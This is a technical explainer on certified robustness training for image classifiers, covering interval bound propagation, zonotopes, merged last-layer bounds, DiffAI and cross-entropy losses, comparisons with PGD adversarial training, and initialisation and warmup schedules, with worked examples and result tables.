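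The bound for B is needlessly high. B can reach 1.5 only if $h_1 = 1.5$, and A can fall to 1 only if $h_1 = 0.5$, so the calculation gives one hidden unit two different values at once. Subtracting before bounding avoids this. The margin is a linear function of the logits, and the logits are a linear function of the last hidden layer, so the two steps combine into a single linear step. Let $w_i$ be the last layer's weights for class $i$, $b_i$ its bias, and $c$ and $r$ the centre and radius of the box for the last hidden layer. The box rule then gives

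$$u_i = (w_i - w_y)\cdot c \;+\; |w_i - w_y|\cdot r \;+\; b_i - b_y.$$

Gowal and colleagues call this eliding the last layer, and they state it for any property that is a linear inequality on the logits, of which the margin is one case. In the example,

$$B - A = 0.5 - 2h_2, \qquad C - A = 1.25 - h_1 - h_2.$$

The unit $h_1$ cancels out of the first expression. Since both hidden units are in [0.5, 1.5], the merged bounds are −0.5 for B and 0.25 for C. The bound for B has dropped by 1 and is now negative, while the bound for C is unchanged.

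The size of the improvement follows from comparing absolute values. Without merging, hidden unit $j$ adds $(|w_{ij}| + |w_{yj}|)\,r_j$ to the bound; with merging it adds $|w_{ij} - w_{yj}|\,r_j$. These are equal if the two weights have opposite signs or if either is zero. If the signs agree, merging saves

$$2 \min(|w_{ij}|, |w_{yj}|)\, r_j.$$

So merging can never loosen the bound, and it helps most when two classes have weights of the same sign on the same hidden units. A and B both have weight 1 on $h_1$, whose radius is 0.5, so merging tightens the bound on their margin by 1. C has zero weight on the hidden units, so merging doesn't tighten the bound on the margin between A and C.

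What remains of the error for C comes from an earlier layer. The box rules lost the link between $h_1$ and $h_2$ when they bounded each unit separately, and merging the last layer cannot restore it. Zonotopes keep the link through their shared error terms:

$$B - A = -1.5 - 0.5e_1 + 0.5e_2 \le -0.5, \qquad C - A = -0.75 - 0.5e_1 \le -0.25.$$

Both of these bounds are exact. The attacker attains them together at the corner (0.75, 0.25).

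| At ε = 0.25 | Margin of B | Margin of C | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed input | −1.5 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| True worst case | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Zonotopes | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Boxes, merged | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Boxes, unmerged | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Zonotopes thus certify an input on which boxes fail. As ε increases from zero, boxes stop certifying this input at 0.1875, half the radius of 0.375 at which a real attack first succeeds.

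After merging, the combined weights depend on the correct class, so a batch of images with ten different labels needs ten different matrices. This is a small drawback with ten classes and a larger one with a thousand. Kaulen and colleagues describe a shortcut for CROWN-IBP, a method that combines box bounds with the linear bounds of CROWN. The shortcut, called loss fusion, computes the final loss directly without a bound for each difference of logits.

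### A gradient step through the bound

The bound uses only products, sums, absolute values and ReLUs. Each is differentiable almost everywhere, so ordinary backpropagation can compute the bound's gradient with respect to each weight. The merged box bound for C is simple enough to differentiate by hand.

Call the first-layer weights $a$ and $b$ for $h_1$, and $c$ and $d$ for $h_2$, so that

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a x_1 + b x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(c x_1 + d x_2).$$

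At the start $a = b = c = 1$ and $d = -1$. The upper bound on $1.25 - h_1 - h_2$ uses the lower end of each hidden interval. At the centre (1, 0) with radius 0.25, these lower ends are $a - 0.25(|a| + |b|)$ and $c - 0.25(|c| + |d|)$. Both are positive, so the ReLUs leave them alone, and the bound is

$$u_C = \underbrace{1.25 - a - c}_{\text{clean margin}} \;+\; 0.25\,\big(|a| + |b| + |c| + |d|\big).$$

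This is the margin at the unperturbed input plus ε times the sum of the absolute first-layer weights. It has the same form as the worst-case change for a linear score, except that the absolute values apply to each hidden unit's weights before the units combine. With the starting weights it gives −0.75 + 1 = 0.25, as before.

The gradient with respect to each weight on $x_1$ is −0.75, the sum of −1 from the clean margin and +0.25 from the absolute value. The weights on $x_2$ do not affect the clean margin, because $x_2 = 0$ there, so their gradients come only from the absolute values. The gradient is +0.25 for $b$, because $b$ is positive, and −0.25 for $d$, because $d$ is negative.

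Gradient descent moves each weight against its gradient. With a step size of 0.1, the weights on $x_1$ rise from 1 to 1.075, $b$ falls from 1 to 0.975, and $d$ rises from −1 to −0.975. Both $x_2$ weights have moved towards zero. The new bound is

$$u_C = 1.25 - 2.15 + 0.25 \times 4.1 = 0.125,$$

half its old value. As long as no weight changes sign, each further step of this size lowers the bound by another 0.125. It reaches zero after the second step and is negative after the third, and at that point boxes can certify the input too.

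Most of the first drop, 0.1125, is a real gain in robustness. After the step the network computes $A = 2.15x_1$ on the region, so the true worst margin of C falls from −0.25 to −0.3625. The other 0.0125 comes from the gap between the bound and the true value, which narrows from 0.5 to 0.4875 because the $x_2$ weights shrink. These weights cancel in A, so they don't help an attacker whose target is C, but the box bound doesn't account for the cancellation and counts both. Lowering the bound therefore also pushes the network away from using $x_2$ in this way, even though its score for B depends on it.

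Over many training steps, the gap can close almost entirely. Gowal and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 100 units on 13 random points in a square, then sampled densely around one of the points to trace the set of outputs the network could actually produce. The boxes were far larger than this set at first but became tight during training. With two input dimensions and so few points, the experiment illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence about images, although the CIFAR-10 comparison at 8/255 is consistent with the same effect.

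The gradient can also vanish. At ε = 0.75 in the example, both hidden intervals have negative lower ends before the ReLU, which sets those ends to 0. Small changes to the first-layer weights then leave the bound for C at 1.25, so its gradient with respect to them is zero. The same happens to the merged bound for B. Those weights therefore get no gradient even though the loss is high. Starting training with a small radius and raising it slowly avoids this problem.

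### DiffAI's combined loss

The raw margin has a drawback as a training loss, which is that it has no floor. Its gradient is just as strong on an image with a bound of −10 as on one with a bound of +0.25, so gradient descent can lower the average by making easy images safer still while the hard ones remain unproved. In DiffAI, Mirman and colleagues passed the bound through the softplus function instead:

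$$\mathrm{softplus}(m) = \log(1 + e^m).$$

Softplus is close to the bound $m$ when $m$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $m$ is large and negative. Its slope is $1/(1 + e^{-m})$, so it multiplies the gradient of the bound by about 0.95 at a bound of 3, by 0.56 at 0.25, and by 0.05 at −3. An image that is already proved therefore still contributes a small gradient, which shrinks as its bound falls further below zero. A hinge loss, $\max(0, m)$, would have zero gradient as soon as the bound was negative, leaving many images only just proved. Softplus is also increasing, so lowering it always lowers the bound.

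DiffAI's full loss adds the ordinary cross-entropy on the unperturbed input:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}}(f_\theta(x), y) \;+\; 0.1 \cdot \mathrm{softplus}\Big(\max_{z \in S} m(z, y)\Big).$$

In the example, the clean cross-entropy is about 0.53. With unmerged boxes, the bound is 0.5, its softplus is 0.97, and the total is about 0.63. With zonotopes, the bound is −0.25, its softplus is 0.58, and the total is about 0.59. The totals hardly differ, although only the zonotope analysis proves the input robust.

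This happens because the small factor of 0.1 makes the total mostly a measure of clean performance. The total is not an upper bound on the worst-case cross-entropy either, which for this input is 0.87. A proof has to come from the bound inside the softplus, not from the training loss as a whole. (A total below about 0.069 would be a proof, since 0.1 × softplus(0) is 0.069 and the clean term is never negative. But a network can have many proved images without getting near that figure.)

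The two terms also act on different weights. At the input (1, 0), the clean cross-entropy has no gradient on the $x_2$ weights because $x_2$ is zero, so only the bound changes them. The division is less sharp in image classifiers, but the pattern is similar. The clean term rewards any feature that separates the classes, and the bound penalizes features in proportion to how much the intervals around them can grow.

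### Cross-entropy on the worst margins

Gowal and colleagues kept the cross-entropy and changed what goes into it. Cross-entropy is normally a function of the logits, but dividing through by the correct class's term shows that it depends only on the margins. With $m_i = z_i - z_y$,

$$L_{\text{CE}}(z, y) = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{m_i}\Big).$$

De Palma names the two properties that turn this into a sound bound. Cross-entropy is shift-invariant: adding the same number to every logit leaves it unchanged, so the correct class's logit can be set to 0 and every other logit replaced by its margin. It is also monotone, rising whenever an incorrect class's margin rises. If $u_i$ is an upper bound on the margin of class $i$ over the region, then at every point $x'$ of the region

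$$L_{\text{CE}}(f_\theta(x'), y) \;\le\; \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{u_i}\Big).$$

In code, the analyser builds an artificial logit vector with 0 for the correct class and $u_i$ for each other class, then passes it to the usual cross-entropy function. Any other loss with the same two properties would also work. Kaulen and colleagues credit the construction to Wong and Kolter, who used it with their convex outer bounds.

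For the example with merged boxes, the vector is 0 for A, −0.5 for B and 0.25 for C, and the loss is

$$\log(1 + e^{-0.5} + e^{0.25}) \approx 1.06,$$

against 0.53 for the unperturbed input. Unmerged boxes give 1.37. One reaches the same 1.37 by giving the correct class its lowest logit and the others their highest, which here means 1 for A, 1.5 for B and 1.25 for C. Gowal and colleagues call such a vector the worst-case logits. Zonotopes give 0.87, which is the true worst-case loss.

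The agreement is exact partly because both margins in the example happen to peak at the same corner of the region, so the network can produce the artificial logit vector, up to a shift. In general, each incorrect class may have its worst point at a different input, and the vector then combines outputs that no single input gives. The loss on this vector can therefore exceed the true worst case even when every $u_i$ is exact. The margin loss does not have this problem because it uses only one incorrect class at a time.

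The cross-entropy value is also less informative about certification than the margins, so a verifier should check the individual bounds. With $k$ classes, a value below log 2 always proves robustness, as it does for the worst-case loss itself. A value of log $k$ or more means that at least one bound is not negative. Between these thresholds, the input may or may not be certified. For three classes, that range is 0.69 to 1.10, which includes both the 0.87 from zonotopes, which certify the input, and the 1.06 from merged boxes, which do not.

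Cross-entropy is the better training signal in one respect, because its gradient covers every rival class. The gradient of the margin loss comes only from the class with the largest bound, here C. Cross-entropy weights the gradient through each bound by that class's share of the sum $1 + \sum e^{u_i}$. For merged boxes the weights are 0.44 for C and 0.21 for B, so both bounds contribute to each step. With only two classes the difference disappears, because the cross-entropy is exactly the softplus of the single margin.

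In Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, the conference version of the work on interval bound propagation, the change of loss and the merged last layer are two of the improvements listed over DiffAI. The full loss is a weighted average,

$$L = \kappa\, L_{\text{CE}}(f_\theta(x), y) + (1 - \kappa)\, L_{\text{CE}}(u, y),$$

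where $u$ is the artificial logit vector and κ is between 0 and 1. At ε = 0 the two terms are identical and this is ordinary training. They began with κ = 1 and lowered it gradually to 0 or 1/2, keeping whichever did better. At κ = 1/2 the bound counts as much as the clean loss, whereas DiffAI gives it a tenth of the weight, although the two numbers are not strictly comparable because the bound goes through a different function. As with DiffAI, the average is not a sound bound itself unless κ = 0.

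To see how much each change matters, Gowal and colleagues trained three sizes of network on MNIST at ε = 0.4, ten times for each combination. They chose a larger radius than the usual benchmarks use to strain the method. The table gives the median share of test images that box bounds could not prove robust. Every test used the merged bound, so the columns differ only in how the networks were trained.

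| Network | Softplus, unmerged | Softplus, merged | Cross-entropy, unmerged | Cross-entropy, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30.09% | 26.21% | 25.67% | 24.94% |
| Medium | 20.24% | 19.96% | 18.10% | 18.02% |
| Large | 18.32% | 18.03% | 16.39% | 16.33% |

Cross-entropy helps at every size, by 1.3 to 4.4 percentage points depending on the network and merging. Merging makes a clear difference only for the small network with softplus, where it removes 3.9 points. With cross-entropy, it removes 0.7 points for the small network and less than 0.1 for the other two, well within the variation between runs. Gowal and colleagues attribute the pattern to capacity, arguing that a larger network can adapt its weights until even the looser bound is tight.

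They also report that merging makes the results more consistent from run to run. Their quartiles support this for the medium and large networks, but for the small network with cross-entropy the interquartile range widened from 2.7 points to 3.5.

The comparison does not explain why cross-entropy does better. Its softplus runs applied the function to the margin of each incorrect class, so they also had a gradient for every incorrect class, and the gain cannot come simply from using more than the largest bound. One remaining difference is that cross-entropy's weights on the incorrect classes add up to less than 1, so a class that is far from winning gets very little of the gradient when another is close. With separate softplus terms, the weight on each class does not depend on the others, so eight classes that are far from winning can together get more weight than one that is close. Testing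 whether this accounts for the gain would take a further experiment.

Merging adds little computation and never gives looser bounds, so bounds on differences of logits have become the standard input to the loss. The bound-based loss in Kaulen and colleagues has this form and uses interval bound propagation to compute the bounds. But the other term of the average has changed since 2018, and the more recent methods they compare combine the bound with the loss at an attacked input instead of the clean one.

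## How this differs from training against attacks

Adversarial training, the main alternative to certified training, lowers the loss at an input found by an attack instead of the loss on an over-approximated output. The true worst-case loss is at least the attack-based loss and at most the bound-based loss. For the example network at ε = 0.25, a simple attack reaches the point (0.75, 0), where the cross-entropy is 0.76. The true worst-case cross-entropy is 0.87, and merged boxes give a bound of 1.06.

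An attack and a sound bound can each settle whether an input is robust, but in opposite cases. A positive margin found by an attack proves that the network is vulnerable, while a negative one shows only that this attack failed. With a sound bound, only a negative margin is conclusive, and it rules out every attack within the allowed perturbations, including those not yet invented. Training lowers the loss, and a low loss is conclusive only if it comes from a sound bound.

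The proof covers only the input region given to the analyser, so a network certified at ε = 8/255 may fail at 9/255. Adversarial training has the same limit, since its attacks search only that region.

The ordering also depends on all the losses using the same label. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses a training loss whose attack part compares the network's output at the attacked input with another network's predictions instead of the correct label. Melis et al. point out that this part is no longer a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

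### How an attack can miss the worst case

A small change to the example network makes it vulnerable in a way that a reasonable attack overlooks. Suppose the weights on $x_2$ are 2.5 and −2.5 instead of 1 and −1:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2.5x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 2.5x_2).$$

At (1, 0), C is still the closest rival, with a margin of −0.75. Both ReLUs stay on throughout the region at ε = 0.25, so the margin of C is $1.25 - 2x_1$. An attack that follows the gradient of the margin loss lowers $x_1$ to 0.75 and leaves $x_2$ unchanged. Further steps keep it at (0.75, 0), where the margin is −0.25. But at (0.75, 0.25) the logits of A and B are 1.5 and 1.75, so the network predicts B.

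A random start helps only if it is close enough to that corner. B has a larger margin than C when $x_2$ is above 0.15, which is true of one random start in five. Ten independent restarts would all miss the corner about 11% of the time. An attack on the cross-entropy would find the corner in a single step, because the cross-entropy's gradient also depends on B. The merged box bound for this network is 1.0, so the box analysis correctly does not prove robustness.

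Such misses also happen with real images and much stronger attacks. For example, Gowal and colleagues could turn one image of an eight into a two only by exhaustive search. It is harder to say how often they happen, because exhaustive search is possible only for small networks.

### What each gradient changes

The two kinds of training also adjust different weights. With the original weights, the sign-gradient attack from (1, 0) again ends at (0.75, 0), where the margin loss of −0.25 is this time the true worst case. The attack therefore solves the inner maximisation exactly, and any remaining difference between the two methods comes from the box's over-approximation.

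As before, $a$ and $b$ are the weights from $x_1$ and $x_2$ to $h_1$, and $c$ and $d$ are the weights from $x_1$ and $x_2$ to $h_2$. The margin at the attacked input is $1.25 - 0.75(a + c)$, which does not depend on $b$ or $d$ because $x_2$ is zero there.

| Weight | Value | Gradient at the attacked input | Gradient of the box bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| $b$ | 1 | 0 | +0.25 |
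| $c$ | 1 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| $d$ | −1 | 0 | −0.25 |

Both losses have the same gradient with respect to the $x_1$ weights, so a step of size 0.1 on either improves the true worst margin by 0.1125. Only the step on the box bound also shrinks the $x_2$ weights, which narrows the gap between the box bound and the true worst case. The attack-based step leaves that gap at 0.5.

An attack on the cross-entropy would reach the corner (0.75, 0.25), where $x_2$ is positive, so its weights get a gradient. For $b$ that gradient is −0.08, so gradient descent raises $b$, which helps at this corner. The box bound penalizes the size of $b$ whatever the sign of $x_2$, and the cross-entropy on merged boxes gives $b$ a gradient of +0.11, so gradient descent lowers it.

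In a network this small, training on attacks would soon make the input certifiable too. Each attack-based step lowers the box bound by 0.1125, simply because the margin grows, and after three steps the bound is negative. The gap is far larger in deep networks. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, measured it for a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The cross-entropy computed on interval bounds was about 980,000 after training with ten-step PGD, compared with 1.92 after training on the interval bounds themselves.

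Stronger attacks reduce this loss somewhat. It was 1.7 million with five steps of PGD instead of ten. De Palma and colleagues attribute the difference to multi-step attacks producing networks that are closer to linear within the perturbation region, which tightens the bounds. But a lack of local linearity can't fully explain loose boxes, because the example network is exactly linear on its region at ε = 0.25 and boxes still fail on it.

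### Certifying networks trained on attacks

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev compared the two kinds of training on 500 test inputs in their 2018 DiffAI paper. For each network they reported the ordinary test error and a proven upper bound on the adversarial error, which is the share of inputs for which their analyser could not rule out an attack. The MNIST figures below are for ConvSuper, a convolutional network.

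| Setting | Training | Test error | Ceiling on adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | Boxes | 1.0% | 3.6% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | PGD | 1.2% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.007 | Boxes | 52.8% | 64.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.007 | PGD | 35.4% | 100% |

On MNIST, training on boxes reduced the number of unproved images from 444 to 18 out of 500, while test error differed by only one image. On CIFAR-10, where ε was a little under 2/255, the box-trained network's error rate on clean images was 17 percentage points higher, and the analyser still failed on almost two thirds of the inputs. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since both training methods and verifiers have improved a great deal.

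Training with boxes is also faster. PGD with $k$ steps needs $k$ forward and backward passes to find the attacked input and one more to update the weights. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps on MNIST, which makes 41 passes per update, compared with about two for interval bounds. Many adversarial training runs use fewer steps to save time. De Palma and colleagues found that an epoch with ten-step PGD took almost twice as long as one with five steps. In the same timings, methods that combined a single-step attack with interval bounds took slightly less time than five-step PGD.

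De Palma published a more recent comparison in 2026, using a much stronger verifier. He trained one network with ten-step PGD, then used it as the teacher for a second network with the same seven-layer architecture. The student's training loss combines an attack with interval bounds and includes a term for matching the teacher's internal features, so this is not a test of pure bound-based training. He measured adversarial accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard suite of multi-step gradient attacks and random search. For certification, he ran branch and bound for up to 600 seconds per image.

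| Setting | Network | Clean | Adversarial | Certified (first 500 images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Student | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Student | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 47.2% | 34.2% | 17.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Student | 43.8% | 32.3% | 32.6% |
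| ImageNet at 64×64, 1/255 | Teacher | 40.3% | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet at 64×64, 1/255 | Student | 28.2% | 17.9% | 5.6% |

The teachers are more accurate on clean images and under attack in every setting, but the students have far higher certified accuracy. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the student's clean accuracy is 6.7 points lower than the teacher's and its adversarial accuracy is 2.6 points lower, while its certified accuracy is 64.4%, compared with 1.2% for the teacher. At 8/255, the student's clean accuracy is 23 points lower.

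The certified column covers only the first 500 test images, because branch and bound takes so long on networks trained purely on attacks. The other columns cover different images, which is why the TinyImageNet student can have a higher certified accuracy than adversarial accuracy. That would be impossible on the same images. The first 500 images can also be unrepresentative. On the reduced ImageNet, students trained in the same way had an average certified accuracy of 14.1% over the whole evaluation, far above the 5.6% in the table. Comparing the teacher and student within a row pair is still fair, because both were tested on the same 500 images.

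A teacher with low certified accuracy may still be robust, as with the PGD-trained MNIST network of Mao and colleagues. At 2/255, the verifier proved robustness on 6 of the 500 images. On the full test set, the teacher misclassified about 27% of images, either without an attack or under AutoAttack. For the remaining 72% or so, nobody knows whether an adversarial example exists.

AutoAttack searches in several different ways, and all of them failed on these images, which suggests that most of the images are robust. However, Melis and colleagues note that networks trained on attacks often do worse against stronger attacks or adaptive ones, which are designed with the particular defence in mind. The true robust share of the teacher could therefore be close to 73%, but it could also be well below the student's 64%.

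The student's uncertain share is only about six points. The student is clearly the better choice for someone who needs a guarantee. For someone who only wants resistance to known attacks, the teacher is better on both relevant measures.

### Certified training as a defence against attacks

De Palma and colleagues tested whether interval bounds harm resistance to attacks, as the teachers' better results under AutoAttack might suggest. They tuned certified training methods for adversarial accuracy instead of certified accuracy. They had some reason to expect an improvement, because networks trained on stronger attacks have smaller interval bounds, and lowering the bounds directly might have a similar effect to training on stronger attacks.

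The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is much faster than PGD because it moves every pixel by the full ε in a single step. But a network trained on FGSM can suddenly lose its resistance to multi-step attacks while still resisting FGSM, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. In experiments with an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, accuracy against seven-step PGD fell to nearly zero about halfway through training, while training accuracy against FGSM rose sharply. At ε = 24/255, accuracy against PGD was zero by the third epoch.

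Catastrophic overfitting shows why a lower bound on the worst-case loss is a risky training target. The network can lower the attack-based loss by becoming robust, or by changing so that the attack no longer finds the inputs that cause high loss. Training purely on interval bounds cannot fail this way because it uses no attack.

On this residual network, however, pure interval training did not work at all, because the bounds were astronomically large at the start. De Palma and colleagues instead added bounds to the attack. Two of their methods, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP, mix the attack-based loss with the interval loss. The third, ForwAbs, is their own and adds a cheap penalty on the width of the bounds. It starts from the width of the input box and multiplies by absolute weights at each layer, ignoring the ReLUs:

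$$\delta^1 = 2\epsilon\,|W_1|\,\mathbf{1}, \qquad \delta^k = |W_k|\,\delta^{k-1}.$$

The penalty is a coefficient times the sum of the widths at the last layer. In the example network at ε = 0.25, each hidden unit has width 1, A and B each have width 2, and C has width 0, so the sum is 4. ForwAbs gives the true box widths here because every ReLU is on. In general it overestimates them, but it takes only one extra forward pass, half the computation that interval bounds need.

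All three methods prevented the collapse of FGSM training at both 8/255 and 24/255. This experiment shows only that prevention is possible, because the coefficients were chosen using the test set and the plotted runs are those with the smallest coefficients that worked.

A second experiment used N-FGSM, a stronger single-step attack that adds random noise to the image before the step. The noise prevents catastrophic overfitting at small radii but not at large ones. The settings were tuned this time on separate validation images, for the highest accuracy under AutoAttack at 24/255 on CIFAR-10. Exp-IBP reached 13.7% on the residual network, compared with 12.4% for five-step PGD and 15.8% for ten-step PGD. Its lead over five-step PGD is no larger than the standard deviation between runs. The same settings greatly reduced adversarial accuracy at 12/255, for which they had not been tuned.

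The benefit also depends on the data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the methods prevented the collapse at large radii but lowered average adversarial accuracy at smaller ones. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, N-FGSM never collapsed by itself, but adding MTL-IBP made it collapse at a radius of 12/255.

Shallower networks gave better results. On a five-layer convolutional network, Exp-IBP matched ten-step PGD at 15.3%. The size of the interval bounds may explain this. Before training, the interval loss at 24/255 was about 11,000 for this network, 870,000 for the seven-layer one and $2 \times 10^{16}$ for the 18-layer residual network. A deeper network has to change more before its bounds are small, and it is likely to lose more accuracy as it does.

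De Palma and colleagues also tested the attack part of the loss without the bound, using the seven-layer networks that earlier work had trained for certification. Trained on the single-step attack alone, the network had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack on MNIST at 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The best published networks that combined such an attack with interval bounds reached 94.0% and 36.5%. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, however, the single-step attack alone gave 74.5%, while the best mixed loss gave 69.3% even though it used a multi-step attack.

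#### Pure interval training against PGD

The most surprising results come from training the seven-layer network for longer, over 160 epochs, with a radius that grew slowly over the first 80. With this schedule, training on interval bounds alone was stable and did better against AutoAttack than ten-step PGD training at the larger radii. The last column gives the share of images certified with interval bounds only, so a complete verifier might certify more.

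| Setting | Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified by IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 39.4% | 29.4% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD, 10 steps | 77.1% | 40.1% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | IBP | 31.7% | 21.7% | 21.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | PGD, 10 steps | 58.4% | 21.1% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 24/255 | IBP | 23.5% | 16.7% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 24/255 | PGD, 10 steps | 40.0% | 15.1% | 0% |
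| CIFAR-100, 24/255 | IBP | 7.3% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 24/255 | PGD, 10 steps | 23.6% | 6.2% | 0% |

The lead at 16/255 is too small to mean much, since the 95% confidence intervals over five runs overlap. At 24/255 they do not overlap, so the difference is probably real, but both classifiers are very weak. The IBP network classifies fewer than a quarter of unperturbed images correctly, compared with a tenth for random guessing. Its interval loss of 2.22 is barely below the 2.30 a network would get by giving all ten classes the same score. The usual CIFAR-10 benchmarks go no higher than 8/255, where pure IBP is almost 11 points worse than PGD under attack and 38 points worse on clean images.

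Giving the bound a small weight in the loss works better at 8/255. With a mixing weight α of 0.005, Exp-IBP reached 38.4% accuracy under AutoAttack and 76.3% on clean images, which made it slightly more robust than five-step PGD (37.3%) but less robust than ten-step PGD. Interval bounds could certify none of its test images. So in this setting, the weight that helps against attacks is far too small for interval bounds to certify the network. The robustness to attacks of a network tuned for certified accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how robust certified training can make a network.

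Earlier studies had reported that certified training could beat PGD training on accuracy under attack, including at 8/255, but their baselines were weak. Mao and colleagues found 36.1% adversarial accuracy for their best certified method and 35.9% for PGD, measured with different attacks. De Palma and colleagues got 37.8% on the same kind of network with N-FGSM, which trains on a single-step attack and uses no bounds. They attribute part of such differences to regularisation, since they used weight decay and Mao and colleagues penalised the absolute size of the weights.

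## Optimising the loss, and why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Before training, the bound-based loss is often far too large for gradient descent to work with, and De Palma and colleagues found that it grows steeply with network depth. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues traced much of this growth to how deep-learning libraries choose the initial random weights.

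A linear layer turns a vector of box widths δ into $|W|\delta$, so each new width is a sum of $n$ terms, where $n$ is the number of inputs to the neuron. None of the terms is negative, so none of them cancel. If the random weights are symmetric around zero, the next ReLU halves the average width, because an interval $[l, u]$ is then as likely as its mirror image $[-u, -l]$, and ReLU turns these two into intervals whose widths add up to $u - l$. From one ReLU layer to the next, the average width therefore changes by the factor

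$$\frac{E[\delta_k]}{E[\delta_{k-1}]} = \frac{n_k}{2}\, E|W_k|.$$

In an ordinary forward pass, positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so a sum of $n$ terms grows only like $\sqrt{n}$. Standard initialisations therefore shrink the weights in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is not enough for interval widths because they add without cancelling. With the common Xavier initialisation, a layer with $n$ inputs per neuron widens the box by a factor of $\sqrt{n}/4$, or about 45 for 32,768 inputs. Shi and colleagues plotted the growth for a small convolutional network whose four layers have 27, 576, 576 and 43,264 inputs per neuron. By the formula, these layers together widen the box about 2,400 times.

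### Raising the radius slowly

Gowal and colleagues dealt with this by starting from ordinary training and making the problem harder step by step. If $s$ rises from 0 to 1 during this phase, a linear version of their two schedules is

$$\epsilon_s = s\,\epsilon, \qquad \kappa_s = 1 - s\,(1 - \kappa_{\text{end}}),$$

where κ is again the weight on the clean loss and $\kappa_{\text{end}}$ is its final value. At $s = 0$ the box is a single point and the bound is exact. As the radius grows, the weights have time to adapt and keep the boxes small. The training loss may rise during this phase even while the network improves.

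The example network from the earlier sections shows why the order matters. At ε = 0.75, the merged box bound for C has no gradient on the first-layer weights. It can have one through $h_1$ only if the lower end of that unit's input interval, $a - \epsilon(|a| + |b|)$, is positive, which at this radius requires $a > 3|b|$. At ε = 0.25 the gradient exists, and 14 of the steps worked out earlier bring $a$ to 2.05 and $|b|$ to 0.65. These values satisfy $a > 3|b|$, so the bound at ε = 0.75 then has a gradient too.

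The drawback is that training takes a long time. On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues trained for 3,200 epochs, including 5,000 steps of ordinary training and 50,000 steps during which the radius grew. Later methods with similar schedules also took thousands of epochs.

### Keeping widths constant and ReLUs alive

Shi and colleagues set out to shorten the schedule. They drew the initial weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and chose its standard deviation σ so that the average width stays constant. For such weights $E|W| = \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, and setting the factor above to 1 gives

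$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{2\pi}}{n}.$$

These weights are much smaller than usual, which weakens the ordinary signal. In a layer with 576 inputs, the box keeps its width, but the typical activation shrinks to about a fourteenth of its size. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this can harm early training, when the radius is small and certified training is close to ordinary training.

The second problem they found is that interval training turns many ReLUs off for the whole region. Such a unit has an output interval of width zero, so turning units off is an easy way to tighten the bounds, but the classifier can no longer use them. Batch normalisation counteracts this by subtracting the mean of each neuron's values over a batch and dividing by their standard deviation, which moves the intervals back towards zero, where units are neither all on nor all off. Shi and colleagues computed the mean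 and standard deviation from unperturbed images and applied them to the bounds. Earlier networks for certified training had batch normalisation after some layers or none, and Mao and colleagues, in their work on CTBENCH, found faults in how it had been used.

Finally, they added two penalties for the period in which the radius grows. With $\bar\delta_0$ for the mean width of the input box, $\bar\delta_i$ for the mean width before the $i$th of $m$ ReLU layers, and a tolerance τ between 0 and 1, the tightness penalty is

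$$L_{\text{tight}} = \frac{1}{\tau m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\!\Big(0,\ \tau - \frac{\bar\delta_0}{\bar\delta_i}\Big).$$

It is zero for a layer as long as the mean width there is at most $1/\tau$ times the width of the input box. The other penalty compares the units that are always on with those that are always off. For each layer, $\alpha_i$ is the ratio of the two groups' contributions to the mean of the interval centres, and $\beta_i$ is the same ratio for the variance:

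$$L_{\text{relu}} = \frac{1}{\tau m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big[\max\!\big(0,\ \tau - \min(\alpha_i, \tfrac{1}{\alpha_i})\big) + \max\!\big(0,\ \tau - \min(\beta_i, \tfrac{1}{\beta_i})\big)\Big].$$

The total loss is the bound-based loss plus $\lambda(L_{\text{tight}} + L_{\text{relu}})$, where λ falls from its starting value to zero as ε reaches its target. The final phase uses the bound-based loss alone.

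The table shows how much each part contributed for a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Each row is an average over five runs of 160 epochs.

| Training | Clean error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|
| No batch normalisation | 57.08% | 69.43% |
| Batch normalisation after convolutions only | 57.21% | 69.21% |
| Batch normalisation after every layer | 53.80% | 67.01% |
| The same, with the new initialisation | 54.59% | 67.63% |
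| The same, with both penalties but the usual initialisation | 52.45% | 66.34% |
| All parts together | 51.72% | 65.58% |

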